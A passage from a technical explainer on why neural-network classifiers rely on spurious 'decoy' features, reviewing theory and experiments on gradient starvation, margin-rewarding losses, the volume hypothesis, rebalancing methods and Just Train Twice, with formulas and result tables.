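The theorem fits the photograph example only loosely, because the proof treats the overlap between features as small, while the tag and the person overlap heavily, mostly appearing in the same photographs. The theorem also compares networks after training. The penalty on large weights gives the simplified training problem a single best solution, so the starvation comes from the loss and the data, regardless of how training reaches that solution.

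Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the effect with two classes of points arranged in interlocking crescents. When no straight line could separate the classes, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that followed both crescents. The researchers then moved the crescents slightly, which opened a narrow gap between them, and the network separated the classes almost entirely by their horizontal position. Longer training, a different optimiser and several common forms of regularisation did not restore the curved boundary.

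If large margins starve the other features, then limiting the margins should help the network learn them. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this by replacing the penalty on large weights with a penalty on large scores, which they call spectral decoupling:

loss = log(1 + e^(−m)) + (λ/2)·f(x)²

In this formula, λ sets the size of the penalty. Under the same approximations as before, each example's pull no longer depends on the other examples.

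One test of the penalty used coloured handwritten digits. The task was to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, but a quarter of the labels were wrong, so predictions based on shape could be right at most 75% of the time. Colour matched the label 80% or 90% of the time in the training pictures and only 10% of the time in the test pictures.

| Training | Accuracy on test pictures |
|---|---|
| Ordinary log-loss | 23.7% |
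| With the penalty on scores | 68.4% |
| Ordinary log-loss, pictures without colour | 73.0% |

The penalty did not stop the network from learning the colour. When the researchers removed the digits and left only the colour, both networks scored 9.4%, so both were still following it. But the ordinary network was almost certain of its answers, while the penalised network was less certain, and its response to the digit's shape could outweigh its response to the colour. The researchers conclude that the network's failure to learn other features is a bigger problem than its learning the decoy.

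They illustrate this with an imagined chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can fit the book perfectly by finding the arrows. The positions still contain information about how to play chess, but the network has little error left to learn it from. This corresponds to q = 0.

The coloured digits are weaker evidence about the effect of ease, because during training the colour was more reliable than the shape as well as easier to learn. Pezeshki and colleagues also chose each method's settings by its accuracy on the test pictures, as is usual for this dataset.

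A second experiment used CelebA portraits, with hair colour as the label, and a variant of the penalty with four settings to tune. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training pictures. The penalty raised accuracy on blond men from 40% to 83%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%.

Limiting the margins cannot fully remove the preference for a decoy. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* proves that, as the penalty on scores becomes very strong, a linear network's decision boundary approaches the one it would learn with squared error. That boundary is still biased towards the large clusters. A small ReLU network trained on four clusters of two-dimensional points behaved the same way.

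### A proof for XOR with a decoy

The calculation of the remaining pull assumed that the network first learns only the tag. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that something like this happens when a nonlinear network trains from random weights.

An input is a list of d values, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two values differ (the same-or-different task, or XOR). The third value is the decoy, which matches the label in all but a fraction q of the examples. The other values are noise.

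The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, each with its own output weight, and the score is the average of their weighted outputs. SGD trains both layers on the log-loss, starting from small random weights and using new examples at every step. The proof divides training into three phases:

1. **Signs align.** At first, some units count the decoy in the wrong direction because their weight on the decoy and their output weight have opposite signs. Training corrects this almost at once, in a number of steps that shrinks as d grows.
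2. **The decoy takes off.** Each unit's weight on the decoy now grows exponentially. The part of the unit that responds to the XOR signal grows exponentially too, but it gets a much smaller initial push, by a factor of about √d. By the end of this short phase, the decoy determines the network's answer on nearly every example.
3. **The signal starves.** This phase takes up most of the training. The margin is about +γ on ordinary examples and −γ on exceptions, and γ keeps rising. The decoy's growth slows down as the ordinary examples lose their pull. The signal's growth shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(−γ), so the signal stays close to its starting size.

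Gradient descent initially pushes units harder towards the decoy because the decoy correlates with the label on its own, while neither of the two XOR values does. It pushes a unit towards XOR only to the extent that the unit's random starting weights already respond to the right combination of those values.

The theorem shows that after about log(d)/η steps, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary examples and 0% on exceptions as d grows. Earlier research had proved that a network of this type learns XOR in about that many steps when there is no decoy. The network had enough time and data to learn the signal, so its failure must come from the decoy's interference and not just from the difficulty of XOR. This is stronger evidence for starvation than a learning curve that only shows the network learning the decoy first.

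The proof assumes that the share of exceptions shrinks faster than 1/log(d) as the input length d grows, which rules out a constant share such as 5%. Only the third phase uses this assumption, because there the decoy's margin must keep growing until it reaches about log(log(d)). With a constant share q, the margin stops rising near log((1 − q)/q), the same limit as for the tag.

LaBonte and Muthukumar simulated what happens then. Their inputs had 100 values, the network had ten hidden units and each step used 5,000 new examples. When exceptions were common enough, the weights on the decoy grew exponentially and then shrank. Around step 500, several units began to pick up the XOR signal. In separate runs with 50 units, the network eventually classified the exceptions correctly as well.

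The network still responded to the decoy, though. Its units split into two groups, one responding to the signal and the other to the decoy, and the signal group was larger when there were more exceptions. Changing the decoy in an input would still change such a network's score, even where it no longer changes the answer. In this sense, a network can keep relying on the decoy after it has learned the right rule.

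For a simplified version with a single hidden unit, the researchers derive the same formulas as for the tag, a margin of log((1 − q)/q) and an average pull of 2q(1 − q). The signal then grows exponentially at the rate

R = 2q(1 − q) × log((1 − q)/q)

and overtakes the decoy after a time that is inversely proportional to R and depends only weakly on the signal's starting size. With a starting size of 0.001, this takes about 27 time units when 5% of the examples are exceptions, and about 570 when 0.1% are. In this simplified model the signal always wins in the end, and the share of exceptions determines how long that takes.

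The result might not carry over to ordinary training on photographs. LaBonte and Muthukumar's network sees new examples at every step, so it cannot memorise the exceptions. A network trained repeatedly on the same 10,000 photographs can memorise the exceptions, which would then do much less to make it learn to recognise the person. The proof also covers only two-layer networks, values of +1 and −1, and one signal competing with one decoy.

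### Do linear networks have the same bias?

In the two-input example, even a linear classifier relied on the strong feature at first. This seems to contradict a theorem by Hermann and colleagues that linear networks have no availability bias and ReLU networks do.

They consider two features with strengths a_1 and a_2. Each feature's average is +μ in one class and −μ in the other, and a larger μ makes the feature more predictive. They change the strength of one feature slightly and measure how much this alters the function the network has learned, ignoring changes in its overall size. If the function is more sensitive to the stronger feature, they count the network as biased towards availability.

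In a linear network, the sensitivity to both features is exactly zero, whatever their strengths. In a ReLU network the two sensitivities differ, but only from the ninth derivative onwards. The difference has the same sign as

(a_1·μ_1)² − (a_2·μ_2)²

so the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of strength and μ. When both features are equally predictive, this is always the stronger one. A decoy that is right 85% of the time would only have to be about 1.24 times as strong as an object feature that is right 90% of the time. The theorem gives the direction of the bias and says little about its size.

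The proof relies on three approximations:

- The network has two layers and is so wide that the neural tangent kernel describes it.
- The spread of the examples within each class shrinks to zero.
- A simple quadratic curve takes the place of the exact ReLU kernel.

Hermann and colleagues compared the quadratic curve with the exact kernel in a simulation with 50 training examples per class and found the same trend. But that simulation also used a very small spread, so it does not test what happens when examples within a class vary a lot. Both features predict the label almost perfectly when the spread is this small, so the formula may not hold for features that are right only 85% or 90% of the time.

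The vanishing spread also explains the apparent contradiction. When all the examples in a class are nearly identical, the linear kernel has only one pattern left, so there is no second pattern that could be faster or slower. The sensitivity measure changes the strengths of the patterns but keeps the patterns themselves fixed. A network with a single pattern can therefore change only in overall size, so its sensitivity has to be zero, and the theorem implies nothing about learning speed.

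Nor does it show that a linear network gives both features equal influence. Written in terms of the feature values z_1 and z_2, the one remaining pattern is proportional to

a_1²·μ_1·z_1 + a_2²·μ_2·z_2

If the decoy is twice as strong as an equally predictive object feature, it counts four times as much.

When the data have realistic spread, the weaker pattern reappears and a linear network can learn it. The best linear fit then compensates for differences in the patterns' strength, which agrees with the small bias Hermann and colleagues found in their experiments with linear networks. Linear models can still rely on a tag if training stops early or they memorise the exceptions.

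A ReLU network with unlimited data and training time could compensate in the same way, because the ideal classifier for these data does not depend on feature strength. The bias that Hermann and colleagues measured in trained ReLU networks must therefore come from how the networks learn from limited data in limited time.

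## Is gradient descent the cause, or are the network, the loss and the data?

Gradient descent is only part of the cause. A classifier can prefer an easy decoy even when its weights are chosen at random, and the loss and the training data add preferences of their own. Researchers separate these influences by changing one and keeping the others fixed:

| Possible cause | Test | Result that would support it |
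|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Find the weights by another method | Reliance on the decoy falls |
| Architecture | Draw weights at random and keep those that fit the training data | These networks rely on the decoy too |
| Loss | Stop rewarding ever larger margins | Reliance falls with the same network, optimiser and data |
| Data | Change how many examples contradict the decoy, or how varied the objects are | Reliance changes with the same network, optimiser and loss |

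### Random weights already favour some rules

Suppose a linear classifier has one input for the tag and one for the person, and the two always agree in training. The person input is +1 or −1 and the tag input is +4 or −4. We draw both weights at random between −1 and 1 and keep the pairs that classify the training photographs correctly, which is half of them. If we then show the classifier a tag without a person, 87.5% of the remaining pairs follow the tag. For a tag s times as strong as the person, with s at least 1, the share is

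1 − 1/(2s)

When the tag and the person are equally strong, the share is 50%. The preference for the tag comes from the tag's strength and the range of the weights, so it exists even without gradient descent. Gradient descent adds to this preference. When the weights start from zero, it makes the tag's weight four times the person's, and the classifier then always follows the tag.

The two methods differ when the training data contains an exception. If one training photograph has a tag but no person, every pair of weights that classifies it correctly follows the person whenever the two inputs disagree, so random drawing never produces the tag rule. Gradient descent can still rely on the tag early in training.

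Random weights also favour simple rules over complex ones. Suppose a single unit has two inputs, each +1 or −1, and its two weights and constant are drawn at random between −1 and 1. Each rule that copies or reverses one input has a probability of 1/12, while each rule of the "and" or "or" type has a probability of 1/16. The same-or-different rule never occurs, because it needs a hidden layer.

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reviews research that found a similar pattern in larger networks. Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2018) found that randomly drawn weights are orders of magnitude more likely to produce some functions than others, and that a function's probability falls roughly exponentially as it becomes more complex to describe. Teney and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, found that most weight settings of an untrained network compute functions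 of a characteristic complexity, which is often low. Mingard and colleagues (2025) showed that networks generalise worse in a regime where this bias towards simple functions is weaker.

Hermann and colleagues found that depth and nonlinear units increase reliance on a strong decoy, which also suggests that the architecture contributes. But they trained all their networks by gradient descent, so their comparison cannot show whether the architecture would have this effect with another training method.

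### Training without gradients

If the architecture matters most, networks found without gradient descent should generalise about as well as those trained with it. This idea, called the volume hypothesis, holds that among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up far more space than those that don't, so almost any search finds one that generalises well.

*Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* gave early support. It trained one convolutional network with 11 gradient methods and 2 others, and the network generalised far better than a linear model every time.

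In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues used a method called guess and check. They drew all the weights of a small convolutional network at random, and redrew them until the network classified every training image correctly. The networks had over 10,000 weights and only 2 to 32 training images from two classes. On new images, they were about as accurate as networks trained by SGD.

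In a talk on this work, Chiang and colleagues say that they compared only networks with similar training loss, after rescaling the weights. Without this restriction, SGD did much better than guess and check, because guess and check mostly finds solutions with a higher loss.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the near-tie to a poor starting point for SGD. Chiang and colleagues had started SGD from unusually large weights, between −1 and 1. Large weights produce large scores, so the loss becomes tiny as soon as every training image is classified correctly. The gradients then almost vanish, and SGD stops improving while some margins are still small.

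Peleg and Hein repeated the test with 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. From the large starting weights, SGD reached 83.6% accuracy on new images, while guess and check reached 82.8%. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%, but guess and check did not improve. Widening the network helped only SGD, so Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Making the network deeper harmed both methods similarly, which they attribute to the architecture.

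In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved that whether other training methods generalise can depend on the network's shape. They studied matrix factorisation, a simplified model in which the product of several weight matrices has to reconstruct a hidden table of numbers from a few measurements. Guess and check, which draws random weights until some fit the measurements, becomes no better than ignoring the measurements as the matrices get wider. It becomes perfect as the number of matrices grows, at least without nonlinear steps and with suitable scaling. In their experiments, gradient descent generalised well in both cases.

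The amount of data matters too. Guess and check is too slow with more than a few dozen images, so Pakman and colleagues used a technique from physics to estimate how many weight settings reach each level of accuracy. To make this feasible, they allowed each weight only two values, +1 and −1. Their program flips a few weights at a time and steers towards combinations of training and test accuracy that it has rarely visited. It estimates how common each combination is from the size of the correction needed to visit them all equally often.

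The table gives the test accuracy of the paper's basic network on two sets of small images, each with ten classes. "Random" is the most common accuracy among all weight settings that fit the training images perfectly.

| Training images | MNIST, random | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
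| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Gradient descent's lead shrank from about 30 points to 13.5 on MNIST and from 27 to 9 on Fashion-MNIST. But for a deeper network on MNIST, the lead rose from 8.3 points at 300 images to 12.6 at 600. Pakman and colleagues also cite Yang and colleagues (2026), who used larger datasets and found that typical low-loss networks often generalise as well as networks trained by SGD, or better. In one of their examples, once the networks were wide enough, the typical ones generalised worse than those trained by SGD.

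So the architecture explains much of why networks generalise, but gradient descent still contributes. *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (2026) reports that replacing SGD with a method that uses the curvature of the loss profoundly changes the solutions found.

The researchers tested only accuracy on ordinary images, so these results don't show how much the networks rely on a decoy. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) discusses a broader version of the hypothesis, in which volume is the main factor besides the loss that determines what kind of network gradient descent produces. If this is right, a network trained on the photographs should learn whichever rule takes up more volume in weight space.

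One could test whether gradient descent is the cause by using guess and check, which draws random weights until a network fits the training data, on 16 images with a mark that always matches the label. One would then show the resulting networks images in which the mark and the object indicate different labels. Measuring the space around one trained network would not be enough because, as *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out, each region can be small if many regions generalise equally well.

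### The loss rewards large margins

Puli and colleagues attribute reliance on the decoy to gradient descent combined with log-loss. Log-loss never reaches zero, so the weights keep growing even after every training example is classified correctly. For a linear classifier, the proportions between the weights gradually approach those of the maximum-margin classifier, which gives every example a margin of at least 1 with the smallest possible sum of squared weights.

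This can favour the tag even if the person input predicts the label perfectly. For example, a training set might have 100 photographs, 5 of which are exceptions. The person input is ±1, the tag input is ±10, and 10,000 other inputs contain noise of typical size 1.

| | Person rule | Tag rule plus memorised exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the person | 1 | 0 |
| Weight on the tag | 0 | 0.1 |
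| Margin on ordinary photographs | 1 | about 1 |
| Margin on exceptions | 1 | −1 from the tag, about 1 after memorising |
| Sum of squared weights | 1 | about 0.012 |

To memorise an exception, the classifier multiplies that photograph's noise by its label and by 0.0002, then adds the result to the noise weights. This raises the exception's margin by about 0.0002 × 10,000 = 2. The other photographs' margins change by only about 0.04, because their noise is unrelated to the exception's. If we scale both rules to the same total weight, the tag rule's margins are about nine times as large.

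The maximum-margin solution relies more on the tag than on the person only because the tag is strong and the inputs include noise. Without the noise inputs, the classifier could not memorise the exceptions, and the solution would use only the person. If the tag were as weak as the person, the solution would use the two about equally.

Puli and colleagues proved a general version. With enough training examples, the maximum-margin classifier very probably relies more on the decoy than on the object feature if three conditions hold:

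- Fewer than a tenth of the examples are exceptions.
- There are enough noise inputs for the number of exceptions.
- The decoy is strong enough.

The result can hold even when the classifier has fewer weights than training examples.

Longer training does not always help. After 50,000 passes through the training data, Puli and colleagues' linear model still relied on the decoy, although its training loss was only around 10^(−9). The decoy and the better feature were equally simple, since each was a single input. Puli and colleagues argue that simplicity bias describes only the early part of training and does not explain why the model still relies more on the decoy than on the better feature later.

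Gradient descent is not the only training method that favors large margins. A support vector machine, like the one that used the copyright tag on horse photographs, is designed to find a large margin.

The person rule can give every photograph the same margin. The tag rule without memorising cannot, because its margin is negative on exceptions. Puli and colleagues proved that in their linear task, with fewer inputs than examples, a classifier with equal margins on all training examples uses only the object feature. They then tested four losses that discourage margins from growing too large:

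- **Damped loss:** log-loss applied to m × (1 − σ(m/T)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and T sets the scale. This loss falls until the margin m reaches about 1.28T and then rises.
- **Stitched loss:** ordinary log-loss up to a margin of u. Beyond that, 2u − m replaces m, so the loss rises again.
- **Log penalty:** log-loss plus λ·log(1 + f(x)²).
- **Squared penalty:** the penalty on large scores that Pezeshki and colleagues had proposed against gradient starvation.

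They tested these losses on Waterbirds, on hair colour in CelebA, and on CivilComments, a collection of online comments that a network has to classify as toxic or not. In CivilComments the decoys are mentions of demographic groups. The table shows accuracy on the worst group, which is the combination of label and decoy where the network does worst:

| Loss | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
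| Ordinary log-loss | 72.8% | 70.8% | 60.1% |
| Damped loss | 79.4% | 78.6% | 69.6% |
| Stitched loss | 81.1% | 75.9% | 67.8% |
| Log penalty | 82.8% | 78.2% | 68.4% |
| Squared penalty | 81.4% | 80.5% | 69.9% |

The researchers used information about the decoys to choose the settings for these runs. When they chose settings without it, the score for ordinary log-loss on CelebA fell to 57.5%, while the four alternatives scored between 70.3% and 76.7%.

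This is good evidence that the loss matters, because every alternative loss did better on every dataset with the same optimiser. But each figure is an average of only two runs, and the researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each loss. Accuracy on the worst groups also stayed well below 100%, so margins are unlikely to be the only cause.

### Two reasons in the data

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, asked why classifiers use a decoy even in tasks that seem easy because the object feature predicts the label perfectly and a linear classifier can use it. In the simplest such task, with one input for the object and one for the decoy, the maximum-margin classifier ignores the decoy. They identified two properties of real data that lead classifiers to use the decoy instead.

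The first is geometric. A classifier that uses only the object needs larger weights to classify every image in a larger training set correctly with a margin of 1. Nagarajan and colleagues measured this growth on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They suspect it happens because larger sets contain more rare and difficult examples, but they did not prove this.

A tag offers a cheaper solution. The classifier can use the tag for the 9,500 ordinary photographs and needs to recognise people only well enough to handle the 500 exceptions. Let r be the size of the weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for all the photographs, using only the object in both cases. If the tag input is ±1, its weight in the maximum-margin classifier lies between

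1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1

When r = 0.04, the tag's weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the tag then lowers a margin of 1 to −0.2 or less, so the classifier gets the answer wrong. When r = 0.9, the weight is at most 0.11. The classifier in the example based on Puli and colleagues' theorem memorised the exceptions by their noise, but this one can recognise real people in the exceptions and still rely on the tag elsewhere.

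The second reason is statistical: the decoy agrees with the label more often than not, and training stops after a finite time. Suppose the person and tag inputs are both ±1, the tag is right 95% of the time, and there is no noise. Nagarajan and colleagues analyse gradient descent with the loss e^(−m), which behaves much like log-loss at large margins. In this example the tag's weight settles near

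½ × log(0.95/0.05) = 1.47

while the person's weight keeps growing, but only with the logarithm of time. The tag's weight falls to 20% of the person's after about 3,600 time units, and to 10% only after about 5.7 million. The tag never changes an answer here, because the person's weight is always larger. It does make the classifier less confident on exceptions, and a much stronger tag at test time could change the answer.

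To separate the two reasons in neural networks, the researchers made two versions of each image, one with a decoy that matched the label and one with a decoy that contradicted it. They then duplicated the matching images until there were ten for every contradicting one. The duplicates change how often the decoy matches the label but add no new images, so they leave the maximum-margin classifier unchanged. Both a fully connected network trained on MNIST and a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 relied more on the decoy when the duplicates were included.

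This result shows a statistical effect without a geometric one, but it doesn't prove that gradient descent alone is responsible. If the training objective penalizes large weights, the number of copies affects the best solution no matter which method finds it.

### Batch size, step size and noise

Li and colleagues argue that the randomness of SGD can help a network move from the decoy to the object. They assume the network contains two separate parts, one for each feature, and treat every training example as a player in a game. Each example's strategy is which part to strengthen, and its payoff is the resulting drop in its own loss. Strategies with higher payoffs spread, although examples occasionally switch strategies at random.

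The following payoffs come from putting illustrative values into their formula, for a network that has so far learned mainly the decoy:

| An example strengthens | Payoff if all others strengthen the object part | Payoff if all others strengthen the decoy part |
|---|---|---|
| Object part | 1.18 | −0.59 |
| Decoy part | 0.30 | 0.59 |

The examples would all benefit most if they all strengthened the object part, but an individual example benefits more from this than from strengthening the decoy part only if more than 57% of the others also strengthen the object part. Li and colleagues prove that, in their model, the decoy strategy wins in the long run under full-batch gradient descent, where every step averages over all the examples. With small random batches, some contain mostly examples that strengthen the object part. These examples benefit more than any that strengthen the decoy part,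 so the object strategy can spread and eventually win.

The experiments support this only weakly. The researchers trained a network on digits whose colour matched the label 90% of the time. Full-batch training reached 97.1% accuracy on ordinary test images, and batches of 128 reached 98.1%. A network that used only colour would score 90%, so even the full-batch network must have correctly classified at least 71% of the digits with mismatched colours. In another comparison, smaller batches reduced reliance on colour. But smaller batches also mean more weight updates per pass through the data, which could help the network learn a slowly learned feature even if randomness had no benefit.

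SGD's randomness is also no guarantee against decoys, since LaBonte and Muthukumar's network adopted one under SGD.

Noise in the images has the opposite effect. Li and colleagues found that adding random noise to the digits increased reliance on colour, although the noise carried no information about the label. They explain this with a result about the main patterns in a dataset. If a feature's pattern has strength β and the noise has strength s, the squared overlap between the true pattern and the one visible in the noisy data approaches

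1 − s²/β² if β is larger than s, and 0 otherwise

Suppose the tag has strength 2 and the person 1.1. With noise of strength 1, the overlap is 0.75 for the tag and 0.17 for the person. With noise of strength 1.2, the overlap falls to 0.64 for the tag and 0 for the person. Noise hides the weaker feature first, and this happens in the data before any training.

The evidence on learning rate is mixed. Li and colleagues did not vary it in their main experiments. On CelebA, Puli and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy differed by more than 20 points between combinations of learning rate and weight penalty, and that a combination with a larger learning rate did better. They think a large learning rate keeps the margins from growing too far. But in the experiments where a white square marked each class, networks relied more on the square when the learning rate was large. The best learning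 rate probably depends on the network and the decoy.

### When the preference is useful

A preference for simple rules helps a network generalise when the true rule is simple. Pakman and colleagues explain this with guess and check. If a rule takes up a share p of all weight settings, guess and check needs about 1/p attempts to find it. The search behaves roughly like a choice among 1/p candidate rules, so the number of examples it needs grows with log(1/p). A rule that takes up one setting in a thousand therefore needs about a tenth as many examples as a rule that takes up one in 10^30.

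Puli and colleagues attribute reliance on decoys to the preference for large margins, but Peleg and Hein credit the same preference with much of SGD's advantage over guess and check. Removing it could therefore make a network worse on data without a decoy.

Using a cue that is right 95% of the time can also be rational. Suppose a photograph is so blurred that, judging by shapes alone, the chance that it shows a person is only 20%. A tag multiplies the odds of a person by 19, which raises the chance to 83%, provided the tag and the blur are unrelated. A classifier that ignored the tag would make more mistakes on the agency's photographs.

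But this defence applies only if the tag still indicates whether a person is present. In an archive that never prints tags, the same reasoning would lower an 80% chance of a person to 17% because the tag is missing. The defence also doesn't cover photographs in which the person is plainly visible, because the tag adds no information there.

### Which parts of the argument depend on gradient descent

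The premise that training changes the weights only in ways that lower the loss is about gradient descent. It is only approximately true, because a step that is too large or based on a small batch can raise the average loss. The premise that recognizing the tag and recognizing the person both lower the loss depends on the data and would be true for any training method.

Gradient descent strengthens the easier rule faster than the harder one. Guess and check would not produce this difference in speed, because it does not strengthen rules gradually. But the network's architecture, the strength of the tag and the variety of the photographs determine which rule is easier.

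Once a network has learned the decoy, the gradient left for learning the real object, such as a person, depends on the loss and on the training examples where the decoy fails. This matters because gradient descent learns slowly when the gradient is small, and training stops after a limited time.

A network can therefore rely on the tag even if gradient descent is not the cause. A support vector machine can reach the same result, and so can random drawing when there are no exceptions. The case for gradient descent as the cause is strongest when the network learns the tag first, the data contain enough exceptions to correct the mistake, and training stops before the network has corrected it.

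## When does the network learn the real object, and what can make it?

A network learns the real object if enough training examples contradict the decoy, it cannot just memorise those examples, and training lasts long enough. Remedies for shortcut learning help meet one of these conditions or make the decoy less useful. Most of the effective ones require someone to know what the decoy is.

### Exceptions

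Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, varied a decoy's simplicity and reliability separately. Their inputs were lists of +1s and −1s. Each feature was a parity, which is whether a fixed set of positions holds an odd or even number of −1s. Parities over more positions are harder to learn. The object feature always matched the label, and the decoy matched it in a fraction λ of examples. The network had 100 hidden units and trained on new examples at every step.

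The network took longer to learn the object feature when the decoy was simpler, although even a decoy nearly as complex caused some delay. The decoy's reliability mattered little until it was right about 80% of the time. Above that, learning time rose steeply. Even when the decoy was right 99% of the time, the network eventually learned the object feature perfectly.

At the start of training, the decoy's push exceeds the object feature's by a factor of roughly

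(2λ − 1) × n^((c − s)/2)

where n is the length of the input, c the number of positions in the object parity and s the number in the decoy parity. With n = 100, c = 4 and s = 2, the factor is 90 for a decoy that is right 95% of the time and still 20 for one that is right 60% of the time. So even an unreliable decoy can be first.

Once the network has learned the decoy, the decoy's reliability determines how much it slows learning of the object feature. For a network that has learned only the decoy, Qiu and colleagues derived a slowdown equivalent to the 2q(1 − q) formula.

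These networks could not memorise exceptions, because they never trained on the same example twice. When Qiu and colleagues instead used a fixed set of 20,000 examples, in many runs the network had not learned the object feature well by the end of training.

As in LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations, the hidden units split into a group for each feature. After the network had learned the object, the decoy group kept large weights if the decoy was reliable, but it faded when the decoy was right only about 60% of the time. The loss explains why. If the object feature contributes γ_c to the margin and the decoy contributes γ_s when it is right, the average loss is

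−λ·log σ(γ_c + γ_s) − (1 − λ)·log σ(γ_c − γ_s)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). For λ = 0.95, the best γ_s is 2.94 when the network knows nothing about the object. It is 1.57 when γ_c = 3, and it approaches 1.47 as γ_c grows further. The decoy remains worth using because it adds confidence on 19 examples out of 20.

A decoy that always appears with the same class can influence a network even if very few training pictures contain it. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added a fixed pattern to a few training pictures of one class in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have 50,000 or 60,000 training pictures each. They then added the pattern to test pictures and counted how often the network's predicted probability for that class rose by more than ten percentage points.

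When the mark was strong random noise across the whole picture, one to three marked training pictures were enough to clearly raise this count. Small marks generally had a weaker effect. Accuracy on unmarked pictures hardly changed.

The researchers found a similar effect with natural settings such as autumn scenery. They removed every training picture with a given setting, then put back a few that all showed the same kind of object. In five of nine trials, putting back ten pictures was enough to make a pretrained network misclassify significantly more pictures of other objects in that setting as that kind of object.

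Yang and colleagues reduced the effect by penalising large weights or adding random noise to the inputs, but neither method removed it. Both make the decoy harder to learn by penalising or hindering the use of features that few examples contain. A developer can apply them without knowing what the decoy is, but needs to know it to check whether they worked.

This seems to conflict with the finding by Li and colleagues that noise increased reliance on colour, but the two results may be compatible because noise hides the weakest patterns in the data first. It could plausibly suppress a mark that appears on only three pictures and favour a colour that appears on every picture.

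### Rebalancing the training data

Rebalancing is meant to stop the network from lowering its loss by detecting the tag. It gives the four combinations of tag and label equal influence in training, so the tag no longer predicts whether a photograph shows a person. This requires knowing that the tag is a decoy and labelling every training photograph by whether it has the tag.

In the invented example, the smallest groups are the 250 untagged photographs with people and the 250 tagged ones without. There are two ways to balance the data:

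- **Subsampling** keeps 250 photographs from each of the four groups. This leaves 1,000 photographs and discards 9,000.
- **Upweighting** keeps every photograph but counts each exception 19 times, since 250 × 19 = 4,750.

Either way, the average of the label times the tag is now 0, so the tag's weight no longer grows in the first step of a linear classifier.

Upweighting can stop working later in training if the network memorises the 500 exceptions, because their losses are then close to zero and stay close to zero when multiplied by 19. Subsampling avoids this weakness because half of the remaining photographs contradict the tag, so a network that relied on the tag would have to memorise as many photographs as it classified correctly from the tag. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, call the distinction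 between the two methods "hugely important".

Subsampling can discard nearly all of the training data. The Waterbirds training set has 4,795 pictures, but only 56 of them show waterbirds on land, so a balanced subset has just 224 pictures, 56 from each of the four groups. Networks trained on such subsets still do well on Waterbirds, probably because they have already learned a lot about birds from ImageNet.

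Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) increases the weight during training on whichever group of examples currently has the highest loss. Because the average loss no longer determines the gradient, a group with high loss can still drive learning when the average is low. The method also needs a decoy label for every training example.

### Training twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, looked for a way to find the exceptions without labelling the training data. Their method uses the fact that a network often learns the decoy first:

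1. Train a network in the ordinary way, but stop early.
2. List the training examples it gets wrong.
3. Train a new network from the start, counting each listed example several times.

A network that had learned only the copyright tag would get exactly the 500 exceptions wrong. Counting each exception 19 times would then balance the data. Gradient descent would still learn the easier rule faster, but more pressure would remain to learn the other rule.

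On Waterbirds, the list included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. These pictures made up 19% of the list, compared with 1.2% of the training data. The list also included many waterbirds on water, even though their background matches their class, perhaps because waterbirds are the rarer class. Removing them lowered accuracy on the worst group from 86.7% to 80.7%. When Liu and colleagues replaced every listed picture with a random one from the same group, accuracy hardly changed, so the method works by changing the balance between groups, not by finding especially informative pictures.

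The training data need no decoy labels, but a separate validation set does, because the developer has to choose when to stop the first network and how much extra weight to give its errors. If the first network trains for too long, it memorises the exceptions and the list of errors is empty. If the weight is too large, the correlation reverses. For example, counting each exception 50 times would mean that 72% of the weighted photographs of people had no tag.

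Liu and colleagues measured how much this choice matters on Waterbirds. The final network reached 86.7% accuracy on the worst test group when they chose the settings by accuracy on the worst validation group, but only 62.5% when they chose by average accuracy, which was worse than the 72.6% from ordinary training. With a validation set of just 119 labelled pictures, accuracy on the worst test group was still 86.9%.

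The method also depends on the decoy being much easier to learn than the object. Qiu and colleagues tested it on pictures that each joined a decoy (a car or truck) to an object (a cat or dog). The network learned both features at about the same time, so its early errors did not identify the exceptions. After the second round of training, accuracy on the worst group was 53%, close to guessing. The method failed in a similar way on an artificial task where networks learn both features step by step.

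### More data, and when less is safer

Marty and colleagues explain the effect of dataset size by treating learning as compression. Imagine sending someone the labels of N photographs that they already have. You could send a rule, followed by whatever corrections the rule needs. The total cost in bits is

cost = bits to describe the rule + N × average bits per label given the rule

If a rule gives a label probability p, encoding that label takes −log₂(p) bits. Suppose the tag rule takes 50 bits to describe and is right 95% of the time. Each label then takes 0.07 bits when the tag is right and 4.32 bits when it is wrong, an average of 0.286. Suppose the person rule takes 2,000 bits to describe and is always right, so the labels need no additional bits. Without any rule, each label takes one bit.

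| Photographs | No rule | Tag rule | Person rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 bits | 64 bits | 2,000 bits |
| 1,000 | 1,000 bits | 336 bits | 2,000 bits |
| 10,000 | 10,000 bits | 2,914 bits | 2,000 bits |

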